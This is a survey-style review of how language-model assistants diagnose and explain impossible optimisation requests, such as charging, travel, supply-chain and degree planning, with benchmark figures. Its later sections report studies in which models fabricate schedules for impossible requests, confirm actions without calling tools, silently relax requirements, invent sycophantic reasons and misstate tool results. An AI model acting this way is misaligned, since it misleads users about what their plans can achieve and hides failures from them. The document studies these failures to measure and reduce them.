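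The researchers then removed the prepared functions, so the language model had to write its own code for each diagnosis. Accuracy fell to 0% with GPT-4.1 and 33.3% with o3. The models struggled to write code to get a minimal conflict from the solver, and tended to substitute rough methods of their own. o3 could still write code for simpler questions. When asked about a specified change, such as a 10% cut in permitted emissions, it did slightly better without the functions (92.3%) than with them (87.2%). Testing a specified change takes one edit and a fresh run, whereas diagnosis takes a specialised procedure that few people would write from scratch.

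Much of the remaining difficulty is matching the user's words to the names in the code. A user may ask about "max output limits" when the code has a table called "pc" with an entry for each facility. Without the reminder that looks up these names, GPT-4.1's diagnosis accuracy dropped to 41.0%, while o3's hardly changed, at 87.2%. But o3, the stronger model, made mistakes that were harder to notice. Across all types of question, 65% of its errors were logic errors, such as a calculation that ran properly but did not match what the user meant. For example, the car's owner might ask how far "the limit" would have to move, meaning the budget. If the assistant relaxed the cheap-hours limit instead, its calculation could be correct but would not answer the owner's question.

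More recent language models have also struggled when they have to choose the repair themselves. In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) planted errors in working supply-chain models and asked 22 commercial language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to restore feasibility. Each could request the minimal conflict, edit the supply-chain model and run the solver, for up to 20 steps. On average they succeeded in 27.6% of cases, even though they were allowed to delete constraints. Two much smaller language models that the researchers trained for the task, with the solver checking their attempts, had a repair rate of 97.2%.

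About a quarter of the feasible repairs also made no business sense by the standards of supply-chain theory. Ao and colleagues give the example of a relaxed capacity limit that lets a site order ten times what it can physically handle. The solver would accept this plan because the relaxed limit no longer rules it out. OptiChat's users face less of this risk because they say which quantities may change, but they still have to recognise any absurd suggestions the assistant makes.

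### Writing new code for each question

OptiGuide, a Microsoft system described in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023), has no prepared diagnosis function. Its intended users are the planners who oversee the delivery of servers to data centres. They know the business and can judge whether a plan suits it, but most are not optimisation experts.

When a planner asks a question, a component called the coder sends it to the language model with examples of earlier questions and the code that answered them. The language model then writes code, typically a small change to the existing optimisation model. In the paper's coffee-roasting example, "What if we prohibit shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2?" becomes one line that sets this shipment to zero. A safeguard checks the code and sends back any that fails. The solver then runs, and an interpreter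 passes the output to the language model, which writes the reply.

Here the user proposes the repairs. Suppose the car's owner already has the £6.40 plan and asks, "What if I spend at most £5?" The language model adds the budget as a constraint, the solver finds the problem infeasible, and the assistant reports this. If the owner then asks about charging only 35 kWh, the assistant gives a cost of £4.90. The owner has found a workable plan by trial, but to learn that £5 buys 35.3 kWh, they would have to ask for the largest charge the budget allows. This suits a professional planner, who usually has an idea of what to try next, but a lay user who hears "that isn't possible" may not know what else to ask.

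In tests on five kinds of problem, GPT-4 reached 93% accuracy when the prompt included ten examples of the same kind of question, at most 84% with ten examples of other kinds, and 59% with no examples. These figures show how much the method depends on developers having anticipated the question, but they do not measure how well it diagnoses conflicts, because the questions covered all sorts of changes. Simchi-Levi and colleagues later reported about 90% accuracy in use at Microsoft, where the interface shows planners which types of question it supports. They estimated that the system cut the time planners spent investigating delivery decisions by around 23%.

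The safeguard catches code that fails, but Li and colleagues also saw code that ran without errors and was completely wrong, for instance because it matched the wrong piece of text. If the code applied the owner's £5 limit to the wrong quantity, the solver might return a plan costing £6.40, and the assistant could tell the owner that the budget had made no difference.

### When the assistant wrote the formulation

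In OptiChat and OptiGuide, an expert has already written the model, so a conflict probably comes from the data or the user's demands. When an assistant writes the formulation itself, the conflict may also come from its own mistake. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool that builds optimisation models from conversation and treats every infeasible result as such a mistake. The tool returns the solver's message to the language model, prompts it to revise the formulation and tries again.

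Retrying works well if the model has made a mistake, for example by entering a budget of £5 as 5 pence. If the request really is impossible, no correct revision will produce a plan, so a retry that does produce one has probably loosened a requirement. Unless the assistant mentions this, the result is a silent relaxation. The paper proposes distinguishing mistakes from impossible requests before any retry. For impossible requests, a separate agent would obtain the minimal conflict and explain it in ordinary language. Both proposals remain future work.

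### Negotiating a trip

Travel planners also have to turn conflicts into advice for users who know nothing about solvers. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model turns the traveller's request into code for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true. If they can't, Z3 returns the requirements that clash. The language model then looks up more information, proposes a change and waits for the traveller's response.

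In the paper's example, the solver reports that the first flight is invalid. The language model checks the flight data and finds no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford. It searches for destinations that have a flight, picks one and suggests going there instead. The traveller can accept, refuse, state a preference or propose a different change. If the traveller accepts, the language model edits the code and the solver tries again. If the solver still finds no plan, the process repeats with the new conflict.

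The language model therefore chooses which repair to suggest first, using the conflict, the facts it has looked up and anything the traveller has said. The solver checks that the suggested change works, but does not look for the smallest change that would. For the car, the language model might suggest a budget of £7. The solver would confirm that a plan exists, and the owner might agree without learning that £6.40 was enough.

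Hao and colleagues tested the negotiation on 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas and on 12 requests adapted from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States. More than two-thirds of the Christmas requests had at least two problems, such as a low budget and no non-stop flight. Simulated travellers responded to the suggestions. One accepted every suggestion. The others each refused to change one thing, such as the budget, the airline or the destination, and said so when a suggestion would change it.

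The system found a workable plan within ten rounds for an average of 78.6% of the Christmas requests and 85.0% of the adapted ones. With 20 rounds, the averages rose to 81.6% and 91.7%. The type of traveller made a large difference. On the Christmas requests, the traveller who accepted everything got a plan within ten rounds 89.7% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the one who would not change the budget.

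Without the solver, success fell to about 25% on both sets. Part of that drop may come from the test, because this version offered all its suggestions in a single round. Keeping the solver but withholding its reasons gave 63.7% and 80.0%, so knowing the conflict helped more on the Christmas set. The score also doesn't measure how much the traveller gave up. A trip to a different city counts as a success just as a trip slightly over budget does, but a real traveller offered a different city might quit long before the tenth round.

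A more recent travel system, described in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026), calculates the changes instead of having a language model suggest them. When no plan fits the request, the system finds the smallest workable change to the budget alone, the trip length alone and the month alone. The language model only reads the request and explains the answer. Because the system never adds pounds to days, the choice of units cannot affect the result. For the car, the same approach would offer the owner a choice of the three single repairs.

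An exhaustive search confirmed that the method found every change that would work on its own, but it does not offer combinations of smaller changes. Its advice also depends on its price estimates, because it releases a plan only if they imply at least a 90% chance of staying within the budget. When the researchers made prices vary 25% more widely than the system assumed, only 0.7% of its plans still kept to the limit. A traveller who raised the budget by the amount it advised could therefore still run out of money.

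### Repairing a plan the user has already accepted

A cancelled flight or a closed hotel can make a trip impossible after the traveller has agreed to it. The traveller then also wants to keep the arrangements that still work. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of revising such trips, and counted a revision as a success only if it kept every original requirement. Of the 500 trips with a single disruption, 375 had a valid repair.

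| Method | Valid repairs | Average changes per repair | Share of trip kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver plans the whole trip again, with a language model reading the request | 89% to 96% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Repair program reopens only the affected part, without a language model | 96% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Language model edits the itinerary directly | 73% to 85% | 1.0 | 92% to 93% |

The ranges come from using three different language models. The first method adapts Hao and colleagues' planner. It finds a valid trip about as often as the repair program at its best, but its formulation does not reward keeping the original trip, so it changes arrangements that the disruption did not affect. If the assistant then reports only that the trip is "fixed", the traveller may turn up at a hotel that is no longer part of the plan. Dev and colleagues' system limits unnecessary changes by replanning only the parts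 of the trip that a disruption affects. After an attraction closed, it kept 81% of the itinerary, compared with 35% when it planned from scratch.

The other 125 trips had no valid repair because a hotel the traveller required was no longer available. With the same solver, the first method recognised all of these conflicts when it used Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 68% when it used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The language model only extracted the requirements from the request in this method, so errors in extraction alone can make the solver miss a conflict.

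### Several repairs side by side

A repair that changes the requirements as little as possible can still lead to an expensive plan. MOID, a system for planning vehicle routes, therefore considers both the plan's cost and the size of the change. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents the system, which is designed for people who describe a routing problem in ordinary language and want to choose among compromises.

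First, a language model writes programs that check a route against the user's requirements and score how badly it breaks them. A search program then looks for routes that are short and break the requirements as little as possible. It keeps up to ten routes, each with a different balance between the two aims. Finally, the language model writes another program that calculates how each route's broken requirements would have to change for the route to be acceptable. The user might read that one route needs a vehicle with more capacity, while another is longer but needs a smaller increase.

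Applied to the car, this approach could produce the following choices.

| Plan | Cost | Missing charge | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge only in the cheap hours | £2.80 | 12 kWh | None |
| Spend the whole budget | £5.00 | 4.67 kWh | None |
| Pay a little more for a little less | £5.70 | 2.33 kWh | 70p |
| Charge fully | £6.40 | None | £1.40 |

A search for the smallest repair would never return the first plan, because that plan leaves £2.20 unspent while the car is short of charge. But an owner with only a short drive tomorrow might well prefer it. MOID does not favour any repair and leaves the choice to the user, so the user has more to read and compare.

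The score for broken requirements still has to combine different things, such as excess weight and late arrivals, into one number. A language model writes the program that does this, and the user does not set how much each one counts. Li and colleagues found that the scores stayed consistent over ten runs on each of two problems, but consistent scores can still balance lateness against excess weight in a way the user would reject.

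MOID was compared with OptiChat and an earlier routing system on 50 types of impossible problem, each with 25 locations. MOID did clearly better on two standard measures of how well a set of plans covers the available compromises. OptiChat was bound to do badly on these, since it returns a single repair and ignores the length of the route. Some of the test requests were also impossible in unrealistic ways, such as one that limited the load on every route to zero units. The experiments had no human users, so it remains unclear whether people choose better from MOID's list than from a single suggestion.

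### Asking first what can move

Gurobi's Explainer, the commercial product for people who build optimisation models, tries to establish what users can change before it ranks any repairs. Users upload a model file and can add specifications, source code or business documents. The product computes a minimal conflict and asks follow-up questions about missing information. In its documentation, Gurobi encourages users to say which constraints are "hard realities", such as a safety limit that cannot move, and which are "policy choices", such as a target for stock levels, which can often be changed.

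The user then receives a report with a plain summary, a mathematical account of the conflict and a ranked list of remedies. A separate function runs a feasibility relaxation to calculate how far each limit would have to move, and the user can restrict it to the negotiable constraints. This makes the advice depend less on a language model's guess about what can change, provided the user answers the questions well. Gurobi's documentation gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how often the top-ranked remedy is right.

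The ranking favours "effectiveness and minimal disruption to the original model". This is a reasonable aim for a modeller, since a small edit is easier to check and defend, but disruption to the model matters very little to the person who has to live with the plan. Raising the car's budget from 500 to 640 and cutting the charge from 40 to 35.3 each change a single number, but the first costs the owner £1.40 and the second might leave the car short of its destination.

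Lay users have no specification to upload, so the assistant has to ask them for the same information. The rules of *Trip+* require this unless the user has authorised a direct verdict of "no solution". The question is much easier to answer if it includes figures. If the assistant only asks "Can you relax the budget or the charge?", the car's owner has to guess how far either would need to be relaxed. Two short solver runs, one for each requirement, would supply the amounts.

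## Does the wording keep what the solver found?

An assistant can formulate a request correctly and run the right calculation, then lose or change part of the result when wording the reply. Researchers test this step separately by giving a language model correct output and comparing its reply with that output. In the car example, the model would receive the minimal conflict and the lowest cost of 640 pence, and its reply should convey both without adding anything.

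Few researchers have tested this step with an optimiser, but more have tested it with tools that explain a machine-learning model's predictions, for example why a bank's software rated a loan applicant as a bad risk. In both cases, a language model turns a short table of exact results into a few sentences for someone who cannot check them.

### From a "why not" question to a list of reasons

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* reports the most direct test with an optimiser. Its degree planner chooses courses to suit the job a student wants, and its method, LLMxMIP, answers questions such as "Why is Programming Fundamentals not planned at semester 4?" in five steps.

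1. A program turns the question into a constraint, here that Programming Fundamentals must be in semester 4.
2. It adds a second constraint, that the new plan must be at least as good as the current one.
3. The solver looks for a plan that meets these two constraints and all the original ones. If none exists, it returns a minimal conflict.
4. The program translates each constraint in the conflict into a sentence, using templates that an expert wrote in advance, and links any two constraints that share a decision variable. The researchers call the result a graph of reasons.
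5. A language model receives the sentences and the links, and writes the reply.

The second constraint helps distinguish two kinds of refusal. If the conflict doesn't include it, moving the course would break the degree's rules. If it does, the student could at best get a plan that suits the job less well.

A minimal conflict always produces a connected graph. If the constraints formed two groups with no shared variables, the solver could satisfy each group separately and combine the two partial plans to meet every constraint.

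The researchers tested whether the links help by giving GPT-4o the same conflicts with and without them. The conflicts came from the degree planner and from project scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of activities as early as possible. Each average below covers 65 replies.

| | Degree planning, plain list | Degree planning, graph | Project scheduling, plain list | Project scheduling, graph |
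|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned | 64% | 84% | 69% | 85% |
| Words per reply | 62 | 82 | 85 | 107 |
| Fog index (years of schooling) | 20.9 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 15.6 |

With fewer than five reasons, the model could give a complete explanation even from the plain list, so the three constraints in the car's conflict should cause little trouble. With five to ten reasons, replies based on the graph mentioned about 30% more of them than replies based on the list, and with more than ten, about 20% more.

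The links may not account for all of the improvement, because the graph prompt also put the reasons in a different order. Both prompts asked for "a brief explanation", so the model may have left out some reasons to keep the reply short.

### What a missing reason costs

Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming both build on Programming Fundamentals, and a student needs one of the two before Operating Systems Programming. That course is compulsory and runs only in autumn. The degree starts in autumn and lasts six semesters, so the last chance to take it is semester 5. The conflict for semester 4 contains eight reasons besides the student's own request.

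| Reason in the conflict | In the reply based on the plain list? | Does a reader need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A student can't take Programming Fundamentals twice | Yes | Yes |
| Programming Fundamentals comes before Programming Techniques | Yes | Yes |
| Programming Fundamentals comes before Object Oriented Programming | Yes | Yes |
| Programming Techniques doesn't run in autumn | No | No |
| Object Oriented Programming doesn't run in autumn | No | No |
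| One of those two courses comes before Operating Systems Programming | No | Yes |
| Operating Systems Programming doesn't run in spring | No | Yes |
| Operating Systems Programming is compulsory | No | Yes |

The reply based on the graph mentioned all eight, while the reply based on the plain list mentioned three. Those three do not rule out semester 4, because a student could take Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 and Programming Techniques in semester 6 without breaking any of them. The obstacle is Operating Systems Programming, which the second reply leaves out. A student who might be able to get an exemption from that course would not learn that an exemption could solve the problem.

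Every constraint in a minimal conflict is necessary, so a reply that omits one usually gives an argument that no longer works. The argument can still work if another sentence in the reply contains more information than the constraint it translates. Here, a reader who knows that both follow-on courses must come after semester 4, and Operating Systems Programming later still, can already see that it would fall in semester 6, a spring semester. The two reasons about autumn are therefore redundant, and a reply without them would score 75% but still be a full explanation. As a result, you can't tell from the average of 84% how many replies contained an argument that works.

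### Mentioned but wrong

The completeness score counts the reasons a reply mentions, whether or not it describes them correctly. The researchers write that the graph reduces errors, but they did not count false statements. Even the reply they present as free of mistakes makes a small one by telling the student to complete both Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming before Operating Systems Programming, when either is enough. Semester 4 is still too late, but a student who believed the reply might add a course that the best plan leaves out.

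A reply can mention nearly everything and still get much of it wrong. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the output of SHAP, a method that calculates how much each fact about a person raised or lowered a prediction. The models had to explain unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan or compulsory remedial classes, to the people affected. Each prompt listed the three most influential facts, their values, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The results below are averages over 400 cases per model.

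| Model | Facts mentioned | Values correct | Directions correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 99.6% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 94.3% | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

GPT-4o-mini would score very well on a count of mentions alone, but it got the direction wrong more than a quarter of the time. In 86% of all direction errors, the model presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favourable facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. For the car, the equivalent would be a reply that gives the cheap hours as a reason for the high bill.

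The errors occurred where the tool's result went against what most people would expect. In one set of employment data, having one to five years' experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience suggests stability. More women than men had one to five years' experience, so the model stated the direction of the most influential fact correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

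An optimiser is often most useful when its result is surprising. If language models tend to change surprising results to fit common sense, their wording is least reliable when the user most needs it to be accurate. The stronger models in this test largely avoided the problem, but nobody has run the same comparison on a solver's output.

### Questions that assume a reason exists

Some models also invented reasons when the tool's output contained none. In a third of the student cases, all three facts pointed towards passing the year, but the models still had to explain why the student needed remedial classes. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B then presented favourable facts as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

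A user's question can create the same pressure. "Why is Programming Fundamentals not planned at semester 3?" implies that semester 3 is impossible or worse, and neither is true. The course runs in both seasons, Programming Techniques could still follow in semester 4 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 5, and the changed plan would suit the student's job equally well. Given only the plan and the course data, a language model answered this question by inventing a clash with other courses' prerequisites.

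LLMxMIP avoids this error because it tests the presupposition before explaining anything. The solver looks for an equally good plan with the course in semester 3 and finds one, so there is no conflict to explain. The correct reply is that semester 3 would be just as good.

Ties like this are common in optimisation. If the car's owner agrees to pay £6.40, the car needs 12 kWh at the higher rate. That takes less than two hours, and six hours at that rate are available. An owner who asks why the car charges in the first of those hours and not the third should hear that it makes no difference. A language model without the solver's analysis might instead produce the false explanation that the first hour is cheaper.

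The researchers attribute the invented clash to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. One reply is not enough to confirm that explanation or to show how often the error happens. The scored sample included only questions for which the solver had found a conflict, so the 84% and 85% figures don't cover questions with false presuppositions.

Checking the presupposition is usually quick enough for a conversation. In degree planning, the solver typically computed a conflict in about a hundredth of a second. In project scheduling, the median time for a conflict was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to find the original plan, and more than three-quarters of the conflicts took less than a minute.

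### Numbers and units

Language models copy numbers more reliably than they describe directions or rankings, but a reply with several details is more likely to contain an error. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 explain 100 predictions from the same kind of table, with four facts in each reply. The model got 99.0% of the values, 95.8% of the directions and 90.0% of the rankings right, but 31 of the 100 replies contained at least one error. The researchers chose the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement, so 31 is probably higher than usual.

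One example reply, about a student's chances of passing an exam, contains all three kinds of error. It changes the figure for how often the student goes out from 4 to 5, reverses the effect of weekend drinking, and swaps the importance of going out with that of past failures. The reply reads smoothly, and a student without the table would have little way of knowing that anything was wrong.

A solver's output may also need converting before a lay user can understand it. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested small language models on quantities written in different ways. In the unit conversions, 265 of the 301 remaining errors were off by exactly a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. Such an error could turn the solver's 640 pence into £64 or 64p. Most car owners would notice that, but they might miss the same mistake in a less familiar quantity, such as the power a house can draw.

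### How often the whole reply is faithful

In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reply as a whole preserves a tool's output. Their assistant answers questions about predictive models by calling one of 11 functions and putting the result into words. The researchers wrote the correct function output for 71 questions by hand, then judged whether each reply kept that information without adding unsupported claims. The replies passed in 93.6% of cases when the questions were about a model that classifies the sentiment of text, and in 91.5% when they were about one that predicts heart rate.

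The test used one small language model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. The yes-or-no judgement also counts a wrong number and an unnecessary sentence as equally bad. Still, a failure rate of 6% to 9% is too high to ignore. If an assistant chose the right calculation 90% of the time and described it faithfully 92% of the time, and these errors were independent, only about 83% of its replies would have both the right calculation and a faithful description.

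Nguyen and colleagues also used a language model to judge the replies, and its verdicts matched the human ones about 90% of the time. Labelling every reply faithful would have matched the human verdicts more than 91% of the time, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show that the model can detect unfaithful replies.

Older assistants of this kind filled in fixed templates, which rarely distort a tool's output but work poorly for follow-up questions. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the conversational part of one such assistant with their own and kept the same tools, 30 lay users answered 92.1% of questions about a diabetes predictor correctly, up from 59.0%. Users gained far more from getting an answer than they lost through occasional unfaithful wording.

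### What OptiChat's accuracy score leaves out

OptiChat's roughly 90% diagnosis accuracy measures whether it called the right function with the right arguments, not how it worded the reply. Chen and colleagues scored three other types of question the same way. For questions about why the plan does not do something else, a language model compared the new objective value with the expected one, and the researchers then checked the constraints and answers that the model had passed. A planning study with 131 participants did not score its explanations either.

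Chen and colleagues defend their method by reporting that, across the whole test set, the component that words the replies "does not hallucinate" as long as the function and arguments are correct. This is plausible, because the functions return short, clear results. But they don't explain how they checked the replies or what they counted as a hallucination. The observation also covers only the prepared functions, not the code that OptiChat writes for "why not" questions.

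The replies printed in the paper suggest that their definition was narrow. In one, a user asks how profit depends on production capacity, and OptiChat reports an increase of "40.20 units of profit" at one facility. It doesn't mention that this is the gain per extra unit of capacity, or that it holds only for small changes. In another, OptiChat correctly gives the profit after a 20-unit increase in capacity, but it also calls the change "efficient" and says it barely affects operating costs, neither of which is supported by the reported result.

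In a third example, a manager asks why the company can't use a single recovery centre, a site that handles returned products. OptiChat reports that the solver found no feasible plan with only one, and adds that one centre "might not have sufficient capacity". That is a reasonable guess, but the obstacle could be something else, because the procedure for such questions only adds a constraint and solves again, without identifying which constraints conflict. A manager who believed the guess might pay for a larger centre and find the plan still impossible.

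Both replies about profit would pass a test that checks functions and arguments. Checking objective values would not detect the guess about the recovery centre.

Tests of other assistants often have the same gap. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that many benchmarks give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same score if both lead to a wrong answer. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice assistants, avoids this by scoring the outcome and the conversation separately. One check compares the final state of a database with the correct one, and another looks for false statements in the conversation. An assistant that books the right flight but misstates the fee passes the first check and can fail the second. A third check compares the spoken audio with the intended text, since the assistant can misread a correct amount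 aloud.

### Accurate but hard to read

A reply can also preserve the solver's result but be too hard for a lay user to follow. The LLMxMIP test uses the fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from sentence length and the share of long words. The degree-planning replies scored about 21, a postgraduate level, although the intended readers are undergraduates. The project-scheduling replies scored about 16, roughly the end of a first degree. The index is crude, and course titles such as "Object Oriented Programming" may raise the score without confusing students. The researchers have not yet tested whether students understand the replies.

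Unfamiliar labels are a more serious problem than long words. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, had eight recent models carry out research and business projects for a scripted user. A separate language model judged whether someone who had seen only the conversation and their own files could understand each reply and find the answer in it. Of 480 replies, 54% failed, ranging from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Most failed replies referred to material the user had never seen, or used names the model had made up while working. The judge agreed with the majority of five human annotators 82% of the time, so these rates are approximate.

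An optimisation assistant could easily make the same mistake. "The charge_min constraint conflicts with cap_cheap and budget" accurately describes the car's conflict, but it would mean little to the owner. Replies failed 70% of the time after three or more rounds of tool use, compared with 48% when the model had used no tools. An assistant that computes a conflict and then several repairs would often need that many rounds.

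A reply can be made easier to read without becoming less accurate. Listing the required content encourages a model to keep the facts. When Jiang and colleagues told the models exactly what a reply had to contain, the failure rate fell from 52% to 43%, and the replies also had fewer errors and omissions. He and Martens had less success with a step that asked for smoother, more coherent prose, which encourages a model to move facts around. After that step, the order of importance became less accurate on four of their five datasets.

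## Do assistants admit that a request is impossible?

A clear explanation of a conflict only helps if the assistant admits there is one. It could instead announce a plan that doesn't exist, or change the request until some plan fits. The home-energy study by Jonah and colleagues tested this by giving the language model a tool for reporting that no schedule could meet the request.

### Thirteen conflicts in one household

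In this study, the language model chose the schedule itself instead of relaying a solver's result. If no schedule would work, it had to call the reporting tool and commit no start times.

The researchers wrote 13 scenarios for a household with a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric car that needs six hours of charging.

| Type of scenario | Number | What goes wrong | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
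| Deadline | 4 | The cheapest charging window ends after the car has to leave | Pay 5% to 50% more for a window that ends in time |
| Power cap | 2 | The cheapest times overlap, and the house can't run the car charger with anything else | Run the other appliances at a different time |
| Irregular calendar | 3 | The deadline depends on a night shift, or on one of several events | Work out which deadline applies |
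| Impossible request | 2 | No six-hour window fits before the deadline | Report this and commit nothing |
| Conflicting instruction | 1 | The user asks for overnight charging but leaves at 05:30 | Keep to the departure time |
| Tool failure | 1 | The first price lookup returns an error | Try again without guessing prices |

Five models handled each scenario three times with a basic prompt and three times with a guided one. The guided prompt included instructions to put hard constraints before cost and to report impossible requests. Two scenarios were impossible, so each model had six chances per prompt to report this.

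| Model | Correct reports, basic prompt | Correct reports, guided prompt | Fabricated schedules in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% (6 of 6) | 100% (6 of 6) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% (6 of 6) | 83% (5 of 6) | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% (3 of 6) | 100% (6 of 6) | Not stated |
| Qwen-3 32B | 17% (1 of 6) | 67% (4 of 6) | 7 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50% (3 of 6) | 0% (0 of 6) | 6 |

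Qwen-3 failed seven times, each time by fabricating a schedule. Llama-3.3 failed nine times, and in six of those runs it fabricated a schedule. In the other three, it neither scheduled the car nor reported that the request was impossible. Gemini's one failure was also of this second kind. Both kinds count equally in the scoring, but a fabricated schedule is worse for the user, who has no reason to make other arrangements.

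The guided prompt helped GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3, but Llama-3.3 did worse with it. A developer therefore has to test an instruction to be honest about impossible requests on each model to know whether it works.

These percentages rest on very few runs. Gemini's drop from 100% to 83% is a difference of one run. Even six independent successes out of six would be compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The runs were also not independent, because they used a setting that makes a model's output almost repeatable. Claude's perfect record covers only two impossible requests, both about a car that can't finish charging in time, and may not hold for a conflict that takes some arithmetic to find, such as a request for 40 kWh for £5.

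The score also doesn't show whether the model gave the right reason. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a stricter benchmark for voice-controlled homes, includes 476 requests that the assistant cannot carry out because the device doesn't exist, has reached its physical limit, or would have to run at a contradictory time. The assistant gets credit only if it recognises the problem and explains the cause. This is closer to what users need, because a household that wrongly blames its charger may replace it unnecessarily.

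### Possible requests, broken requirements

Some models also broke constraints when a valid schedule existed. GPT-4o-mini exceeded the power cap in every run of those two scenarios, and always followed the instruction to charge overnight even though the car would miss its 05:30 departure. The guided prompt changed neither result, though it raised the model's reporting of impossible requests to 100%. The invalid schedules were much cheaper than the optimum, so a user who compared only prices would have preferred them.

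With the guided prompt, Claude and Gemini still missed the 06:30 deadline, although they had explained it correctly. A householder who read only either explanation would have had no warning that the deadline would be missed. Qwen-3 missed it by about ten hours with the basic prompt but met it with the guided one.

Assistants can also fabricate reports when a request is possible. When Claude had to write its actions as plain text, it confirmed some schedules without calling any tool, although the requests were ordinary and had valid answers. When it used structured tool calls on the same days, it scheduled everything the user asked for.

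Success on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how a model will handle impossible ones. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) had earlier tested a similar assistant in which the language model also commits the schedules. Llama-3.3 70B scheduled all three appliances at the lowest possible cost in all five runs. That study included no impossible requests, and the assistant had no tool for reporting one. In the later study, the same model failed in nine of its 12 runs with impossible requests.

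### What newer models do

Stronger models than these five now exist. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each for a simulated user. A language model then labelled 23 aspects of each run, including what the assistant did when the user's requirements could not all be met.

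Most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative that would work, but some smaller versions did not. Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. The labels are approximate, since they matched the majority of human annotators in about 84% of cases checked across all 23 aspects.

The result for Google's models looks worse than Gemini's in the home-energy study, but the studies used different model versions and different tests. Jonah and colleagues provided a tool used only to report an impossible request, while the assistants in the everyday tasks had to raise the conflict in their own words. A dedicated tool may make it easier to admit a conflict, but neither study compared the same model with and without one.

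Asking an assistant beforehand how it would handle a conflict is not much use. Song and colleagues found that the models' descriptions of their own behaviour matched what they most often did on only about half of the 23 aspects.

A request can also be impossible because the assistant lacks the means to carry it out. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested this by removing a required tool, such as the one that makes payments. Assistants wrongly carried on in 54.6% of cases on average, and in 17.5% when several agents shared the work. These rates suggest that the design of the assistant matters as well as the choice of model. They are weak evidence of how assistants handle conflicting constraints, because noticing a missing tool is a different skill from noticing that two deadlines clash.

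### When an assistant retries until it has a plan

An assistant that uses a solver can still fail to tell the user that a request is impossible if the language model can rewrite the formulation. *ORPilot* treats every infeasible result as a mistake in the formulation and has the language model revise it, up to a set number of times. Once the solver returns an optimal plan, another agent describes it to the user. No step checks that the revised formulation still matches the user's request.

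The paper calls such a mistake "formulation infeasibility" and uses "problem infeasibility" for requirements that really contradict each other or the data.

A mistake in the formulation and an impossible request need different replies. If the assistant has entered the car owner's £7 as 7 pence, correcting the figure gives the £6.40 plan, and the owner doesn't need to hear about the mistake. If the owner offers only £5 and the formulation is correct, the assistant can get a plan only by changing the request or the facts.

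| What the new version changes | Plan the solver returns | What happens to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the budget | 40 kWh for £6.40 | The bill is £1.40 over the limit |
| Makes the 40 kWh target soft, with a heavy penalty | 35.3 kWh for £5.00 | The battery is 4.7 kWh short |
| Raises the cheap-hours limit from 28 to 40 kWh | 40 kWh for £4.00 | The car gets 28 kWh, because the charger can't deliver more in four hours |

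The solver would correctly mark all three plans as optimal. If the assistant presents one of them as the answer to the original request, that is a silent relaxation. The third plan is the most dangerous because it appears to meet both of the owner's wishes at a very good price.

According to *ORPilot*, truly impossible requests have a different outcome: the loop will use up its attempts and report a failure, because no reformulation can make contradictory requirements hold. This holds only if the language model keeps every requirement when it revises the code. But the paper also counts "a missing relaxation" among the mistakes that a retry can fix, and a model that may add relaxations needs information about which ones the user would accept.

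It is unknown how often the loop relaxes a request without telling the user. The benchmark tests on one of the three problem sets left out infeasible problems, and in the large supply-chain example the data guaranteed that a plan existed. The tests show that an infeasible result is a poor signal of a faulty formulation, because in most of the benchmark problems that ORPilot got wrong, the solver returned an "optimal" value for the wrong problem and the loop never started.

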